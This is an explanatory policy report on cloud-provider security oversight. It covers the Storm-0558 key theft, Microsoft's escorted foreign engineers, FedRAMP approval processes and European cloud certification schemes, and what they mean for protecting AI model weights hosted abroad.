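The Board recommended that CISA check each year which security practices the big cloud providers had adopted and publish the results, including the names of any providers that refused to answer. It found that the government's existing rules for approving cloud services did not consistently require good key management, so a provider with this weakness could still have been approved. None of the recommendations were binding on the providers.

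### What the Board could not establish

Nobody outside Storm-0558 is known to understand how or when it obtained the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider took the key when Microsoft created it and that a quantum computer broke the encryption. It was still working on them nine months later. In March 2024, its leading theory was still that the key had left the secure system through an operational error and that the intruders had found it through the engineer's account, but it had no log or file to prove this.

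The engineer's background makes the theory plausible. The engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, a telecoms software company that Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials. Between April and August 2021, the group was inside Microsoft's corporate network, where it looked for documents about identity systems and Azure management. This is the only other intrusion by Storm-0558 that Microsoft knows of, but no direct evidence connects it to the theft of the key.

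The Cyber Safety Review Board could not rule out that the group had also taken other keys or sensitive data. Microsoft replaced other signing keys in the summer of 2023, which would make any stolen copies useless from then on, but someone could have used them before the replacement.

### A Russian intrusion and Microsoft's reforms

In January 2024, while the Board was still conducting its review, Microsoft disclosed that another group had broken into some of its most sensitive corporate email accounts. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US government has attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Nearly two months later, Microsoft added that the group had also accessed some of its source code and internal systems. The Board did not investigate this intrusion but counted it as further evidence of a poor security culture. That seems fair, since the intrusion suggests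 that Microsoft's problems went beyond one neglected key, though it doesn't show what an attacker can reach with a stolen key.

Microsoft had announced a reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, and the Board wanted the company's chief executive and directors to oversee it closely. Rob Joyce, a Board member who was then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he had seen "significant effort" to clear out outdated technology and improve basic security. He was well placed to judge, but his comment does not show that Microsoft had become harder to attack. Microsoft's own figures for engineers assigned or keys replaced would have the same limitation. The yearly check by CISA that the Board proposed would have given customers more information, because an outsider would have compared Microsoft with its rivals.

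By the time the Board reported, Microsoft no longer charged customers extra for its more detailed security logs, a change they could easily verify.

### Who could hold such an inquiry in 2026

The Trump administration dismissed the Board's members on 20 January 2025, along with those of every other advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security. In a memo, the department gave its reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The dismissals ended the Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked intrusion into at least nine telecoms companies.

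The department's deputy secretary told senators the following month that it would re-form the Board "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported. In May, four Democratic senators asked the department to do so immediately (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025)). The Board's seats were still empty in November 2026.

There were reasons to redesign the Board before appointing new members. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that it had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. When the Board reviewed the Microsoft intrusion, its members included officials from CISA, the FBI and the NSA, all of which had helped respond to it.

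In the meantime, companies mostly investigate themselves. When Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide for most of a day in November 2026, Microsoft wrote its own report, attributing the disruption to a defect in a July update, a surge in traffic and servers already out of service. Microsoft said no attack was involved. This may well be right, but no independent body has checked. AI companies also largely investigate their own breaches, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

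Two bills would create a successor. Senator Ed Markey's bill, from September 2026, proposes an independent five-member board that could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings (ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*). The ROOT CAUSE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in November, would put a board inside CISA. That board would need a majority vote to open each investigation and would have no enforcement power (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*). Subpoenas would be useful against a company less willing to cooperate than Microsoft was. Both bills were in committee in November, and Congress will have to start again on either one if it has not passed by 3 January 2027.

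Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make developers of the most advanced models report thefts of model weights to the Commerce Department (Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). It would give the government early notice of a theft but would not set up an inquiry. The duty would fall on the developer, although a cloud provider might notice first that someone had copied a tenant's model.

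For now, the most likely place for a public inquiry is a congressional committee, which can subpoena witnesses. Johnson (2026) reported in December, in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, that House Democrats had signalled plans to investigate AI companies. A committee can press a chief executive for answers at a hearing, but hearings are poorly suited to months of work on dozens of technical hypotheses. The FBI can do that work, though it would not normally publish an account of the victim's mistakes.

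An intrusion at a data centre abroad would be even harder to investigate. American investigators could subpoena an American provider's records, but they would probably need the host government's help to question a local partner's guards or contractors, and in some cases that government might be a suspect.

### What the theft means for AI data centres abroad

A provider's identity system decides who may log in to what. It is part of the control plane, the layer that spans all the provider's sites, and the theft is strong evidence that one failure there can expose customers in many countries at once. The intruders used the same key to get into the mailboxes of victims with links to Western Europe, the Asia-Pacific region, Latin America and the Middle East. Better fences or stricter vetting of local staff would not have stopped the intruders, because their requests looked like those of legitimate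 users.

There is less evidence about what else the key could have given access to. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key could also have worked on other Microsoft cloud applications, and on other companies' applications that trusted Microsoft's logins. Wiz had reached a similar conclusion. But Microsoft is confident that the intruders used the key only on Exchange Online. Nobody has shown publicly that they could have used it to control the machines in a data centre or read a tenant's stored files.

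The same method could therefore be used to steal model weights only if two further conditions held. The system that controls access to the weights would have to accept a forged token, as Exchange Online did, and the impersonated account would need permission to copy the weights or to grant that permission to someone else. Both conditions seem plausible for a model stored in an ordinary commercial cloud, where administrators often have broad powers, but this intrusion did not demonstrate either.

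At a site in Abu Dhabi, the known checks on visitors and the separate area for the hardware would not stop a login from another continent that appeared to come from an authorised administrator. A limit on the rate of outbound data would slow the theft, provided that administrator's account could not switch it off. But even at one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte model could be copied out in about 23 days, and Storm-0558's intrusion went unnoticed for a month. The limit would therefore be useful only if someone also monitored outbound traffic.

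Giving each foreign site its own identity system would contain the damage from a stolen key, because a key stolen elsewhere would not work there. But every one of those systems would need maintenance, and a small one serving a single overseas site could easily be neglected. This happened to Microsoft's consumer system, the older of two, which missed the automatic key replacement that the newer one received. Separate keys for each customer, as Oracle uses, offer some of the same protection without a separate system for every site.

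A model developer can also rely less on the provider's logins by keeping the decryption keys for its weights in its own system. A forged Microsoft token is then not enough to obtain the keys, although an intruder may still reach weights that are already decrypted on a running machine. The developer can also ask for a log of every read of the weights, sent directly to its own staff and kept for years. The State Department's experience suggests that someone then has to write rules to search those logs, and follow up the alerts even after several have proved false.

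## FedRAMP and Microsoft's foreign-based engineers: approval before use

The US government tries to check cloud services before its agencies use them. Most of this work goes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which dates from 2011 and covers unclassified data. The Defense Department adds its own rules. Yet ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found that for about a decade Pentagon officials did not notice that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems.

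### How a cloud service wins approval

FedRAMP takes its requirements, known as controls, from the government catalogue NIST SP 800-53. They range from login rules and backups to staff screening and fire protection. The more harm a leak would do, the more controls a service has to meet. The High baseline is for data whose loss could have a "severe or catastrophic adverse effect". ATO Pathways' *FedRAMP Rev 5 High Baseline* counts 410 controls in the version before the 2026 reforms. By comparison, G42 says it adopted more than 100 from the same catalogue.

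In a system security plan, the provider explains how it meets each control. FedRAMP's (2023) blank template for the High controls runs to more than 400 pages. A company that builds its service on another firm's approved cloud can mark some controls as "inherited" and write little more about them. This saves repetition, but a mistake in the first approval carries over to every service built on that cloud.

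An outside assessor tests the provider's share of the controls, but not the customer's. FedRAMP decides which firms may do this work, but the provider hires and pays them, so an assessor can lose a client by being strict. A former official at the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that this was like a restaurant choosing and paying its own health inspector. The GSA says that professional auditors who meet ethical standards have no inherent conflict of interest. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and an assessor can lose its accreditation for poor work.

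A government agency that wants the service then reviews the evidence and decides whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP does a final review and lists the service on a public marketplace so that other agencies do not have to repeat the work.

After approval, the provider must report regularly on its security and undergo a new assessment each year. Rules that become mandatory on 1 January 2027 replace monthly submissions with quarterly ones. They also require notice of significant changes and set tiered deadlines for reporting incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

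### One control, from requirement to evidence

Someone who maintains a server can often read or change what is on it. Control MA-5(1) therefore covers maintenance staff who lack a security clearance or are not US citizens. FedRAMP requires the provider to have them escorted and supervised by approved staff who are "fully cleared, have appropriate access authorizations, and are technically qualified". The control allows foreign engineers to do this work but relies on the escort to notice if one of them does something harmful.

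The provider has to turn this into a procedure and describe it in the security plan. A useful description would cover where the engineers work, who employs the escorts, what the escorts know about the systems, and whether they can stop a command before it runs. An assessor could then compare the description with staff records, watch one session and read the logs of several others.

According to its help page, FedRAMP requires providers to describe their staff screening, but any agency that wants rules on citizenship or location must put them in its own contract. The Defense Department had such a rule, which required people who handled sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents.

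### The digital escorts

To satisfy the Defense Department, Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", supervise its foreign engineers online. Dudley (2025), in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*, revealed on 15 July that the engineers included people in China and that the escorts often lacked the technical skill to police the engineers' work. Many escorts were former military personnel whom a staffing company had hired mainly because they already had clearances.

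Wherever the data centre is, an escort who cannot tell a repair from sabotage offers little protection against a spy or an honest engineer under pressure. Chinese law gives officials broad authority to collect data, and experts told ProPublica that Chinese citizens would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services.

ProPublica later obtained the security plan, dated 28 February 2025, that Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Department's IT agency. About two-thirds of the way through the 125-page document, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel" who asked for access to Azure Government, its cloud for US agencies. The plan did not say that the unscreened people included foreigners working abroad or that the escorts could be contractors, and it never mentioned China.

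Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. The plan did disclose the use of escorts, and the government approved it, but the plan did not say that the engineers being escorted were based abroad, which would have alarmed a reviewer. John Sherman, a former chief information officer at the Defense Department, blamed "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". His explanation is partly fair, though a reviewer who read the passage could have asked who these unscreened people were.

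Kratos, the outside assessor, had a better chance than federal officials to learn that the unscreened staff could be foreign. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos told ProPublica that it determines whether providers document their controls accurately. It did not say whether Microsoft had done so, or whether its assessors knew that the staff could be foreign. The Defense Department's IT agency accepted the plan.

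There were clues to the practice outside the paperwork. Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department*, a summary of a ProPublica podcast, says a ProPublica researcher confirmed the practice by searching patent records for "Microsoft" and "escort".

Microsoft defended the sessions, saying they were "tightly monitored" and had further layers of protection. One was Lockbox, an internal review of access requests, according to Dudley (2025), in *Microsoft Says It Has Stopped Using China-Based Engineers to Support Defense Department*. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, said it checked candidates' technical skills at interview and trained them. These measures may have helped, but nobody has published test results showing that an escort could recognise a malicious command.

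### What changed, and whether anyone got in

Within days of the first report, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access the systems, according to ProPublica. The following month, however, his department told ProPublica that using escorted foreigners for "infrastructure support" might be an acceptable risk, depending on their country, and that they would be able to view systems but not operate them. In September the department banned technology suppliers from using China-based personnel on its cloud systems, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

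Microsoft also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud (GCC), which serves civilian agencies. It declined to say whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace those in China, or whether it would keep using escorts. By March 2026 it had stopped using China-based engineers in government systems generally. These promises concern the US government's clouds, so a model developer renting machines in Abu Dhabi would have to ask separately where their administrators work.

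The public record on whether anyone exploited the arrangement is incomplete. In August 2025 Hegseth's office said a review of suppliers' foreign personnel was finished and had identified possible actions, but would not describe them. The Pentagon also opened an investigation focused on Microsoft's China-based engineers. In March 2026 ProPublica wrote that the department was still investigating and that officials thought the practice could have compromised national security. ProPublica's report described no intrusion through the escorts.

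That is weak reassurance because a harmful command in an escorted session could look like approved maintenance in the logs. Investigators would therefore have to work out what the commands did, going back as much as ten years if the records survive.

### Five years reviewing GCC High

The same ProPublica report describes a longer dispute over Microsoft's evidence. Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a group of services, including email and Teams, for more sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020 and soon began using it. FedRAMP started its own review that April.

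FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted it. Microsoft said producing them for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to begin with Exchange Online, the email service. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where along the data's path encryption began and ended, and the reviewers never got that detail.

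Assessors should have been able to fill the gap, since FedRAMP guidance requires them to validate the encryption of all data flows and stores. But a former reviewer said the two assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP they could hardly get the information they needed. Coalfire declined to comment. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and said Microsoft had supplied all the required diagrams. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which Kratos disputed.

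FedRAMP called off the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected, and a new director restarted it in 2024. His team set aside the diagrams and looked at other evidence, but finished reviewing only Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

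FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, largely because refusal would have disrupted agencies already using it. It imposed conditions and attached a report warning of unknown risks. By then several agencies and defence contractors had relied on GCC High for years without this approval, so FedRAMP had lost its main leverage, the power to keep a product out of use until it was approved.

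Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and has since met the conditions. It also says it never received the team's harshest findings. John Bergin, its main contact with the government, admitted that the company's drawings always lacked something, but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for them. He thought FedRAMP should raise any doubts with the assessors it had approved.

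Bergin had a point about the assessors, because an outside audit is of little use if the government cannot rely on it. His complaint about the drawings is less persuasive, because FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template and its reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. All this makes the authorisation poor evidence that the encryption was sound, though it does not prove that Microsoft left data unencrypted. FedRAMP had already authorised the less expensive GCC, whose email Storm-0558 read in 2023.

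GCC High also used digital escorts. Microsoft acknowledged that the written security plan it gave the Justice Department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told officials about them before 2020. A Justice Department employee said officials learned of the engineers in China from ProPublica.

### FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025, the GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a replacement for this paper-heavy process. Providers supply measured results, known as Key Security Indicators, and automate much of the checking. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026) requires every account to have only the permissions its role needs, and only when it needs them. A provider could show this with current data from its login system, which would be better evidence than a paragraph in an old security plan.

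Automation would have been less useful against the escort problem, because software cannot easily show that an escort understood what the engineer was doing. It can confirm that the escort had a valid account and that the engineer's access expired on time. It can also record the country of each login, if someone requests that.

FedRAMP's 2026 rules address the omission in Microsoft's plan more directly. Under the maintenance guidance, providers now "should" document any nationality requirements for maintenance staff, or the lack of them. This is only a recommendation, because the rules use "must" for firm requirements. However, providers must take responsibility for the accuracy and completeness of everything they submit, including when they hire someone else to help (FedRAMP, 2026).

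FedRAMP has few people to check those submissions. Its budget fell from $22 million to $11 million in the 2025 financial year, and by that September it had 28 employees, according to Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). In the same year it issued a record 144 authorisations, according to FedRAMP's *Timeline*. People who have worked for the programme told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. The GSA says FedRAMP's job is to see that agencies have enough information, and "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Agencies must therefore judge security themselves, and they often lack the staff to do so.

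FedRAMP has also replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with classes. The figures below come from FedRAMP's published schedule and FedScoop's 3 November 2026 article, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification to AI company*.

| Class | Nearest old level | 20x certifications in early November 2026 | AI services among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None; a new entry level | 7 | None named |
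| B | Low | 12 from the pilot | Google Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | 1 under the final rules; 14 from the pilot | Perplexity (final rules); OpenAI's ChatGPT (pilot) |
| D | High | None; pilot planned for October 2026 to March 2027 | None |

The new process therefore covers AI services, and nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic, were in the pipeline. But these certificates apply to services that agencies use, not to every site where a developer keeps its models. None of the 20x certificates was at the High level.

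Services can still get High certification through the old process, Rev5. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027 and plans to end existing authorisations by 31 December 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. FedRAMP describes its dates for the Class D pilot as estimates. If the pilot runs late, a new service could have no route to High certification for a time.

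### Sites outside the United States

FedRAMP (2012) told agencies that none of its controls governed where data had to be located, and that a provider could include foreign data centres in its application. The current control on location, in FedRAMP's *System and Services Acquisition*, has two versions. One leaves the choice of locations open, while the other restricts the storage and processing of federal customer data to the United States, its territories and other places under US jurisdiction. The page does not label the versions, but the stricter one presumably applies to the highest class.

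An ordinary data centre in Abu Dhabi would not meet the stricter version, however good its locks and firewalls. A less demanding certificate could cover a foreign site only if the provider included that site in the assessment. A tenant therefore needs to know which services and buildings a certificate covers. The AI Diffusion Rule tried to address these limits by applying the High controls to sites abroad and requiring a separate yearly assessment.

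The location control applies to government data, which usually doesn't include a developer's model weights. A provider could therefore keep every agency's files in Virginia and store a copy of the model elsewhere without violating the control.

### What approval means for a state-linked attacker

FedRAMP's levels are based on how much harm a breach would do, while RAND's are based on how strong an attacker the defences could stop. A FedRAMP High certificate therefore means that the data is sensitive and that the provider has taken on the longest list of controls, not that the system could withstand a hundred skilled people working for a year. The High controls include penetration tests, red-team exercises and procedures for dealing with insiders, but meeting them doesn't place a service at any particular RAND level.

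A properly tested certificate is still worth having because state-linked groups often get in through ordinary flaws and stolen passwords, and routine scanning, logging and access reviews make those methods harder. Approval also creates a written record that prosecutors can use. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform's security and hiding its defects from assessors. She pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Accenture.

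The worst gap for a model developer concerns administrators whom a rival government could pressure, since they may already have legitimate access. The developer should ask who employs the administrators' supervisors, whether a supervisor can block a command, and whether the assessor tested this with a harmful command. It should also ask which countries the administrators log in from and insist on the countries' names, because a vaguer answer can be accurate without revealing the location. For example, "non-screened personnel" accurately described Microsoft's engineers in China.

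## European certification of foreign cloud providers

A European ministry that rents computers from Microsoft, Google or Amazon must consider the risk from its provider's government as well as from Chinese or Russian hackers. The US government might order the provider to hand over the ministry's data or to stop serving it. FedRAMP does not address this risk, because it protects the US government's own data. France's certificate is meant to cover both hacking and foreign legal orders, Germany handles them separately, and the EU has argued for years over whether to combine them.

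The three American companies hold about 70 per cent of the EU cloud market, according to a European Parliament study cited in *Cloud* (2026), an article in the German Digital-Magazin.

### What US law can require of a provider

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, requires American companies to give US law enforcement the data they control, wherever they store it. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) points out that a contract promising to keep data in Europe does not override a valid US warrant. A legal opinion that the University of Cologne wrote for the German interior ministry also concluded that the Act reaches data centres in the EU.

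On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement heard two Microsoft France executives (the Sénat's *Convocation*, 2025). The senators asked about data from UGAP, which buys for public bodies such as schools and town halls (heise online's *Not sovereign*). Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, said under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never get French citizens' data without France's consent (All About Industries' *Microsoft confirms US access to EU data even with local hosting*). He added that Microsoft had not yet handed over any European company's or public body's data in this way since it began reporting on government requests in 2013 (ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*).

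In May 2026, a National Assembly inquiry put similar questions to Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose representatives also answered under oath (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said a judge must approve any CLOUD Act request for the content of customers' data, and that Microsoft challenges such requests in court. She said Microsoft had never disclosed a French public body's data to a foreign authority, but that there had been one case involving a private company in the past three years. This does not necessarily contradict Carniaux, because the case may have come after his testimony or involved a company outside Europe.

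The inquiry's rapporteur asked repeatedly whether the companies would have to comply once they had lost every appeal. Google's representative said the company obeys the courts of every country where it operates. The representatives of Microsoft and Amazon would not give a plain yes or no.

Intelligence requests are harder to count. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies compel American providers to help them collect foreigners' communications. Google said US law allowed it to publish the number of requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. AWS said it had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States, and that its reports cover secret requests too. The inquiry's chairman doubted that anyone could publish an exact count of secret orders. European customers cannot check the providers' statements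 because they cannot inspect the orders.

Washington could also do harm by making a provider cut off service, even if it never read any data. According to Tech Times, Microsoft cancelled the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the Trump administration imposed sanctions on him. European officials cite the episode when they warn of a foreign-controlled "kill switch".

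### SecNumCloud and C5

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency within the prime minister's services, developed the SecNumCloud certification and sets out its rules in *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022). France's defence procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement, tells firms in its *Fiche réflexe Cloud* (2025) to host the infrastructure for their cloud services on a SecNumCloud-certified platform.

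C5 is a catalogue of minimum requirements that the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, first published in 2016. Germany has required a C5 report in health care since July 2025, according to Rödl (2025). A new version, C5:2026, applies to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027 (Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue*).

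| | SecNumCloud 3.2 | C5:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The infrastructure, platform, container or software services that the provider submits | Cloud services, against 168 criteria in 17 areas |
| Who checks | An evaluation centre and ANSSI-approved auditors; ANSSI grants the certificate | An independent auditor, who writes a report for customers |
| How often | Before certification, after major changes, and through continuing reviews | On one date (Type 1) or over a sustained period (Type 2) |
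| Foreign ownership | At most 24 per cent for one non-EU shareholder and 39 per cent for all of them | No cap; global providers have C5 reports |
| Foreign law | Non-EU suppliers must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data | Separate, voluntary criteria on autonomy |

A Type 2 report is more useful to customers because the auditor must find that the controls worked over a period of months. German health care requires this type. France's system gives the government a larger role. The provider hires the auditors, as under FedRAMP, but its customers must agree in their contracts that ANSSI may also audit the service. An evaluation centre also works through a list of minimum checks for each requirement, according to LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*.

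Besides setting the two percentages, the French ownership rules require the provider to have its headquarters in the EU and bar non-EU shareholders from holding a veto or appointing most of the board. Data must stay in the EU, and staff must administer the service from there. The provider must also be able to keep the service running with its own skills, or with help available from at least two other companies, unless its foreign supplier has its own SecNumCloud certificate.

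Under SecNumCloud, engineers who have not passed the stricter background checks can do remote maintenance only through a secure gateway, where someone who has passed them watches live and can forbid an action or demand an explanation. Microsoft's digital escorts were supposed to handle the same situation. The power to forbid an action is valuable, but SecNumCloud requires only that the supervisor be vetted, whereas FedRAMP's equivalent rule also requires technical skill.

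ANSSI warns that its certification standard gives no strong technical guarantee against access by the provider itself, only contractual promises. It advises customers who want more protection to encrypt their data with keys they control. ANSSI describes the standard's protection as robust against the "most common" cyberattacks. That is a sensible aim for a cloud that many organisations will use, but it is well short of RAND's SL4, the level meant to withstand leading state-sponsored groups.

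### The providers' answers

A customer can encrypt its files and keep the keys on its own premises or with another company, such as the French defence firm Thales. If a US court then orders the provider to hand over the files, the provider can supply only encrypted data. This protects archives and backups very well, but it does much less for a running model unless the customer also uses confidential computing. De Bilbao said Microsoft could not supply data when a customer combined the two. Even then, the provider may know who used the service and when, and it can still switch the service off.

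Microsoft says that since 2025 it has had arrangements to keep European customers' data in the EU and a few neighbouring countries. If only people in Europe can access the data, an engineer elsewhere cannot copy it under pressure from another government. European directors may also resist an improper request. But a US court can issue an order to the American parent company, which may be able to replace the directors or change the software that controls access.

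AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. The company told the National Assembly that it is physically and operationally isolated from the rest of AWS, that only European staff handle daily operations, and that it could keep running if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. If the login systems are also separate, this would limit the kind of damage that Storm-0558 did with Microsoft's key. But Amazon still owns the service, so a US court might still be able to order Amazon to obtain the data.

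Two French ventures offer licensed American software under French control. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology. Microsoft says it has no shares in Bleu or operational control over it, and that Bleu has no physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud. Thales controls the other, S3NS, where Google has a board observer with no vote or veto. S3NS won SecNumCloud certification in December 2025 for infrastructure, platforms and containers, but not for ready-made software such as office suites. Google's representative said the certification took five years, and that ANSSI granted it for three years without reservations.

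This arrangement removes the most direct way for a US order to reach the data, because the company holding it is not American. A demand to Microsoft or Google should yield no data if they really have no access to it. But Orange, Capgemini and Thales are large international groups, and a customer would be wise to ask what pressure the US government could put on their American business.

Google and Microsoft both sell systems that run without a connection to their clouds, and both offer AI on them. Google says its version is popular in defence and finance. With no outside connection, an intruder cannot log in from abroad and the provider cannot switch the machines off remotely. The customer still has to trust its own administrators and everyone who brings in equipment or software. It also has to do work the provider would otherwise do, including watching for attacks.

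If a disconnected system includes a proprietary model, the weights are in a building that the customer controls and the developer cannot monitor. As a host government becomes less dependent on the provider, the developer has to trust that government more with its model.

### Updates from abroad

All of these arrangements normally need software updates, which the American company writes even if somebody in Paris installs them. A malicious update could copy decrypted data, weaken the login checks or stop the service on a chosen date. US authorities tried to compel something similar in 2016, when a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone. No American cloud provider is publicly known to have sent a European customer a sabotaged update.

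SecNumCloud requires providers to inspect incoming software in a separate zone, check that each update is authentic and harmless, and block it if necessary. Authenticity is fairly easy to check, since a digital signature shows who issued the update, but the signature would not help if the issuer were acting under a secret order or had been hacked. Proving that a large update is harmless is far harder, because a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary programming mistake.

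The provider can refuse a suspicious update, but this leaves known vulnerabilities open to other attackers. Bleu and S3NS could probably run for some time without help from Microsoft or Google. How long they could do so safely depends on whether their engineers can repair software they did not write. Neither company has published a test of this.

SecNumCloud also requires inspection of technical data leaving the infrastructure, such as billing records and logs, so that the provider can remove anything confidential. An update designed to leak data through those records would have to get past this check, but it might still leak data through a customer's ordinary connections, which the rule does not cover.

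### The dispute over an EU certificate

The EU wanted a single cloud certificate to replace the national ones. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, published a first draft of the EU Cloud Services Scheme (EUCS) in December 2020. Later drafts added requirements similar to the French rules on ownership and foreign law for the highest certification level. France was their main supporter, while the Netherlands and several other countries objected. A March 2024 draft removed the requirements, which pleased the American providers and angered several large European companies.

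The scheme then stalled. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* (2026) still called it "forthcoming" after June 2026, and there is no public sign that the EU has adopted it since. Germany has already aligned C5:2026 with the scheme's middle level, "Substantial".

Two proposed laws now affect the outcome. The first is a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, the law under which the EU creates certificates, which the European Commission proposed on 20 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes Major Cybersecurity Package To Strengthen EU Cyber Resilience* (2026), ENISA would normally have to draft a scheme within 12 months of a request, and suppliers classed as high-risk could not obtain EU certificates. A supplier would be high-risk if it were controlled by a country that the Commission had designated as a cybersecurity concern.

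Several governments doubted that the EU had the power to do this, since member states are responsible for national security (Mondaq, *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence*, 2026). By 3 December they had reportedly abandoned the plan to designate countries (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, 2026). That leaves the ban on certificates in doubt, because it depended on the designations. The Commission had hoped for a political agreement by early 2027 (Karniyevich, *New EU Cybersecurity Package*, 2026).

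The argument about American ownership has moved to the second proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the Commission published on 3 June 2026. The Act would require public bodies to assess how sensitive each cloud use is and buy a service at one of four levels.

| CADA level | Main requirement | Share of government data expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and infrastructure in the EU | 70 per cent |
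| 2 | All operating staff in the EU, an EU cloud certificate, and safeguards against foreign access or shutdown | 20 per cent |
| 3 | EU ownership and control; citizenship rules for staff | 9 per cent |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, with no foreign interference | About 1 per cent |

Level 2 depends on the unfinished EUCS, so a delay to that scheme would also delay level 2. Levels 3 and 4 bring back the ownership rules that the 2024 draft had dropped, but Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) notes that the Commission could make an exception at level 3 by recognising providers from outside the EU. American companies' chances therefore depend heavily on how the Commission would use that power.

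One requirement would directly help against hackers. Even at level 1, a foreign-controlled provider would have to guarantee that no law obliges it to tell a foreign government about software flaws that nobody has yet exploited. A government that learned of such a flaw early could exploit it before the provider issued a fix.

The European Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report in November. They warned that providers could seek out the most lenient country, and called for common standards and accredited auditors, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They would also require private companies in critical sectors to assess their most important activities in the same way (techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*). The report is not yet Parliament's position, and the target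 for final adoption is late 2027, so at the end of 2026 no EU-wide rule sets how much of a certified cloud an American company may own.

On 27 April 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued C3A, voluntary criteria for judging how independently a customer can use a cloud (Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Criteria enabling Cloud Computing Autonomy (C3A)* (2026)). C5 provides the security baseline, so a buyer can judge security and independence separately. KPMG expects public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure to use C3A when they choose providers (*BSI C3A cloud sovereignty measurable for the first time* (2026)).

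### What the schemes require for AI

SecNumCloud has no chapter specifically about AI chips, model weights or training data, but its general rules apply to them. A provider must keep an inventory of each machine's model, location and owner, which would make a missing chip easier to notice. It must also securely erase a customer's data when the contract ends. However, the rule on outgoing technical data does not limit how fast someone could copy a model's weights.

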